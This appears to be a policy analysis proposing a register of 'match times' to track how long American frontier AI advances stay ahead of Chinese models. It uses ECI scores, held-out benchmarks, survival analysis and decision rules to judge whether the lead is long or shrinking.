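| Early | Chips each country obtains, weighted by performance | Epoch AI | Quarterly figures | China's share rises | Misses chips rented abroad |
| Early | Largest training run, in arithmetic operations | Epoch AI | Irregular | The largest Chinese run approaches the largest American one | Developers rarely publish figures |
| Early | Access to American models, in suspicious exchanges | American developers | Irregular | Rivals collect more answers from each new model | Better detection also raises the count |
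| Early | Researchers leaving top American companies for Chinese ones | Career histories of papers' authors | No regular series | More senior hires | A head count doesn't show what people know |
| Current | Lag in months on the day of a Chinese record | Epoch AI | As models are tested | Shorter lags over several releases | Can fall while American progress speeds up |
| Current | Capability gap in ECI points | Epoch AI | As models are tested | Smaller gaps over several releases | One score can be off by three points |
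| Current | Lag on held-out tests, by domain | CAISI, Artificial Analysis | Selected releases | Shorter lags in several domains | The choice of tasks can favor one side |
| Current | Match times | The register described below | Each advance and each match | Newer advances fall sooner | Misses secret models |
| Late | Cost per task at equal scores | Artificial Analysis | Major releases | Chinese models do the same work for less | Companies can sell at a loss |
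| Late | Market share, in revenue or tokens | Company reports, OpenRouter | Quarterly or continuous | Customers switch to Chinese models | Cheap models attract the most traffic |
| Late | Adoption abroad | Polls, download counts | Irregular | Foreign companies and governments choose Chinese models | Many people download models they never use |

Chips are the easiest input to count. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Such a count needs correcting for smuggling. In the newsletter's October edition, Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

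Counting computing power by company is more useful than counting it by country, because a single company is enough to match an advance. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. By the earlier formula for converting a chip advantage into time, ByteDance should trail by about eight months and DeepSeek by 17. Yet DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, an eight-month-old American model that had set a record. A fall in the chip ratio would be a reason to check other indicators for erosion, but it would not prove that the lead is eroding.

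Access to leading models is harder to interpret as an indicator. In June 2026 the Trump administration abruptly cut non-American users off from Anthropic's most advanced models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026). Two weeks later, one company in China and one in Japan claimed to have equally powerful models. Both had presumably done most of their training before the cutoff, so any effect of the cutoff would have appeared months later.

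The yearly model counts that often appear in news reports are too coarse to show whether a lead is eroding, because a country could release more models every year and still fall further behind. Caixin Global (2026), for example, cites Stanford's AI Index figures of 50 models for the United States and 30 for China.

Domain-specific tests can show erosion that an overall score hides. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. GDPx, a benchmark introduced in November, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, biology and AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose the domains where they expect frontier models to matter most and left out others, such as real estate. This selection suits a register of strategic leads better than weighting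 domains by industry size would.

Prices are a late indicator, and they can move in either direction. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which had a similar score. But K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on the same firm's test of office work. By December, the American lead had grown by this indicator, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 51 points on the revised index at $0.96 per task and no Chinese model scored more than 47 at any price.

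### A register of match times

A register of match times would record how long each advance lasts. When an American model sets a record, the register's keeper writes down the date, the score and what a rival must do to match it, then adds the date when a Chinese model does so. Setting the criterion first prevents anyone from choosing a convenient test afterward.

The table applies this idea to Epoch AI's September scores, which cover models released up to 13 August 2026. It includes every American record since the first reasoning models. A Chinese model counts as matching a record if its central score is higher.

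| American record | Release | ECI | First Chinese model to beat it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3 reasoning model | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3 reasoning model | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
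| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | None yet | over 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | None yet | over 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | None yet | over 2.1 |

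Six of these records were more than a year old by 13 August, and Chinese models had beaten all six within ten months.

Comparing central scores is crude because it ignores measurement error. Epoch AI has since changed its method so that it can estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. In an example from Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A register could use these probabilities to record the dates when a Chinese model first reaches a 50% chance and a 90% chance of being at least as capable.

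Kimi K3's estimated lag depends on the confidence required to say it has matched an earlier model. If the errors in the September scores are independent, K3 had a 68% chance of being better than GPT-5.3 Codex, an 87% chance against GPT-5.2 Pro and a 99% chance against Gemini 3 Pro. The newest record-setting model it had matched was 5.3 months old at a threshold of even odds, and almost eight months old at a threshold of 90%.

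### Why unmatched advances count

The last three rows of the register have no match time, but they still give a minimum for it. Medical researchers have the same kind of data when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they call these survival times censored. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that uses such minimums, so the three rows don't have to be left out.

Suppose a register contains five advances. Rivals matched three of them after four, six and nine months. The other two are still unmatched after five and 12 months. The median of the three known match times is six months, but that leaves out an advance that has already gone unmatched for twice as long.

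The usual solution is a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. For each age at which an advance was matched, it calculates the share of advances still being followed at that age that remained unmatched.

- At four months, rivals match one of five advances, so 80% remain unmatched.
- At five months, one advance drops out of the calculation because nobody knows what happens to it next. Three are left.
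- At six months, rivals match one of those three. The share falls to two thirds of 80%, or 53%.
- At nine months, they match one of the last two, and the share falls to 27%.

The share of advances still unmatched first drops below half at nine months, so the estimated median time to a match is nine months instead of six. The advance that is five months old still contributes to the estimate, because it was still unmatched at four months, when another advance was matched.

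In the real register, the ten known match times have a median of 6.6 months. Including the three unmatched records raises the median to 7.1 months, and it would be 7.2 if those three were still unmatched on 8 December. Including them makes little difference because Chinese developers have matched most of the older records. It would make much more difference if leads were getting longer, since the longest leads would be the last to get a match time.

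The thirteen rows contain less information than their number suggests, because six Chinese releases account for all ten matches and some American records barely improved on the previous one. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. Counting only records at least two points above the last one counted leaves eight advances, and the median is still 7.2 months.

The method also assumes that new advances are no harder to match than old ones were at the same age. If the advances of 2026 are harder to match, the register will underestimate the lead they provide until enough time has passed.

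### Has any Chinese model matched Mythos Preview?

China's lag behind Claude Mythos Preview is counted from 7 April 2026. By 8 December, eight months later, no published ECI score showed a Chinese model matching it. Mythos Preview has an estimated score of 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, according to scaling01. Based on the scores available in July, Kimi K3 had about a 2% chance of being as capable.

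Claims of a match began much earlier, in June, when the Chinese developer Zhipu said its GLM-5.2 model was as good as Mythos at finding security flaws (Mirchandani, 2026, *Chinese AI lab says it can match Anthropic’s all-poweful Claude Mythos*). When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against Mythos Preview in July, the two were too close to separate on four tests of mathematics and science knowledge. GLM-5.2 was clearly behind on the other five, including both cybersecurity tests. Those two tests measure exploiting flaws more than finding them, so Zhipu's claim about finding them might still be true.

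| Criterion | Mythos Preview | Best Chinese result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI) | about 161 | 157.3, Kimi K3 | No recorded match |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, held out) | 80% | 44%, DeepSeek V4 Pro | No recorded match |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 57% | 54%, GLM-5.3 | Close, but Zhipu ran its own test |
| Taking full control of programs (Anthropic's test) | 6% of trials | 4% of trials, GLM-5.3 | Close |

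In cybersecurity, a Chinese model came close after just over four months. The gap in general capability is less certain than the table suggests, because Epoch's September scores stop one day before GLM-5.3's release and also leave out Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.4 and MiniMax-M4.

Kimi K3.1 Pro plausibly matches Mythos Preview. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that in October it beat GPT-6 Astra by two points on the Artificial Analysis index, and Astra's ECI score of 169 is well above Mythos Preview's. If Epoch AI finds that K3.1 Pro has an even chance of matching Mythos Preview, the register should date the match to 23 October, the day Moonshot released the model, and the lead would have lasted 6.5 months. If no model qualifies, the lead will reach 12 months on 7 April 2027.

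Developers' forecasts also belong in the register. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, reported that Zhipu's founder, replying to Elon Musk, promised a model in Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027. The deadline for that forecast is therefore 31 December 2026.

The register measures the US lead from 9 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. OpenAI soon matched that score, but this doesn't affect the lead because the register compares countries. The lead will last 12 months only if no Chinese model matches Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

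### When to call a lead long or shrinking

A register needs decision rules, or every new model will start the same argument again. These three would be a reasonable start:

1. The lead exceeds 12 months if three successive American advances, each at least two ECI points above the one before, reach their first anniversary while the best Chinese model has less than a 10% chance of being as capable.
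2. The lead is shrinking if four Chinese records in a row, from at least two companies, have both a shorter lag and a smaller capability gap than the median of the eight records before them.
3. Otherwise, the evidence shows neither.

For the first two rules, at least two of three held-out tests run by different organizations also have to agree. The reverse of the second rule would show a growing lead.

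The second rule requires four records in a row because shorter runs happen too easily by chance. If the lag only fluctuated, each new record would have a 50% chance of falling below the median, and four in a row would have a 6% chance. But the keeper of the register checks after every release, so a run has many chances to appear. Chinese developers set 12 national records between January 2025 and July 2026, and in a series of that length a run of four would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Four short lags in a row are therefore not enough on their own to show that the lead is eroding.

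Requiring a smaller gap in points guards against the misleading drop in the lag that can occur when American progress speeds up.

The first rule is slow. American advances of two points or more have come about every three months, so three of them would need roughly a year and a half to pass it. Using the second anniversary instead of the first would test for a 24-month lead. All three advances would have to be out by the end of 2026 to pass that test by the end of 2028, so the models needed to show such a lead within Anthropic's time frame probably already exist.

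### Would Kimi K3 have raised a false alarm?

The first rule puts the lead at less than 12 months when Kimi K3 was released, because K3 had almost certainly passed Gemini 3 Pro, which was then eight months old.

The second rule comes closer to signaling that the lead is eroding. The table compares the last four Chinese records with the medians for the previous eight, which run from DeepSeek R1 to Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each lag is measured from the midpoint between the neighboring American records.

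| Chinese record | Lag in months | Capability gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the previous eight | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

All four lags were shorter than the median, and the models came from three companies. A rule based only on months would have indicated a shrinking lead on the day Moonshot presented Kimi K3. The full rule would not have, because the gap in points was larger than the median every time. The difference was a tenth of a point for K3, but at least two and a half points for the three models before it.

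The rule correctly gave no warning, since by November American models had opened a gap of roughly 12 to 17 points over the best known or projected Chinese score. This is a weak test, though, because the rule's author could see the history it had to explain. The rule would need to work on releases after December 2026 to earn much trust.

Other tests would have set off an alarm. K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a fully private test of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 1,543 Elo points for the model, second to Fable 5 with 1,574. With a 31-point difference, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Even a test whose questions developers have never seen can cause a false alarm if it covers only one kind of work and the follower happens to be strong at it. The rules therefore require agreement between tests from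 different organizations.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been a second false sign that the lead was eroding. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it looked like "a historic release", but it lost its high rank on the Artificial Analysis index when Artificial Analysis revised its tests four days after the launch. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% on a different test, of whether coding agents have the judgment of a senior engineer, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did no better than K3.1 Pro, so that gap separates Anthropic from most of its rivals in both countries.

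A register can avoid part of this problem by running the old and new versions of a test side by side for several months. Advances recorded under the old version would still be judged by their original criterion.

### Gaming, secrecy and who could run the register

Once matching the leader's score on the index earns headlines, developers have a reason to tune a model to the index's tests, or to enter many versions and publicize the best. Testing models on new questions helps limit both practices.

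Honest developers can also produce a false match by luck, which is more likely with as many Chinese competitors as Gul counts. Suppose eight Chinese models and three American ones are equally good, and each score has a typical error of 1.5 points. On average, the best Chinese score will be about 2.1 points too high and the best American score about 1.3 points too high. This 0.8-point difference makes the lag look about three weeks too short. Retesting a model on new questions before recording a match would remove most of this bias.

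Some developers have reasons to look less capable than they are. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. As with MiniMax-M4, tests of the public version understate what the company can build, so the register should record the exact version tested and whether the developer disclosed a stronger one.

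Secret models on either side cause a similar problem. If a Chinese company reveals in June that it has used a matching model internally since some time after January, the match happened between January and June. Survival analysis can use that range directly, so the record keeper doesn't need an exact date. A match that stays secret would make the lead look longer than it is, and no statistical method can correct for that.

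No existing organization is ideal for tracking these indicators. Epoch AI publishes scores, release dates and error ranges that anyone can download and check, but it can't score restricted models it can't access. CAISI has tested one restricted model, Mythos Preview, but it is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result. AI companies are even less suitable because Anthropic benefits if the lead looks valuable and fragile, and Moonshot gains customers if its models appear to match the leading ones.

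The most credible arrangement would be for an independent group such as Epoch AI to keep the register and publish all the data, while one American and one Chinese institution each wrote a secret test. Neither country's developers could train on the other country's questions, and few people could dismiss a match that both tests confirmed. The difficulty is getting access to the American models. Chinese models with open weights can run on anyone's computers, but American companies would have to let a Chinese institution's questions reach their best models, probably through a third country that both sides trust not to leak the questions or the answers.
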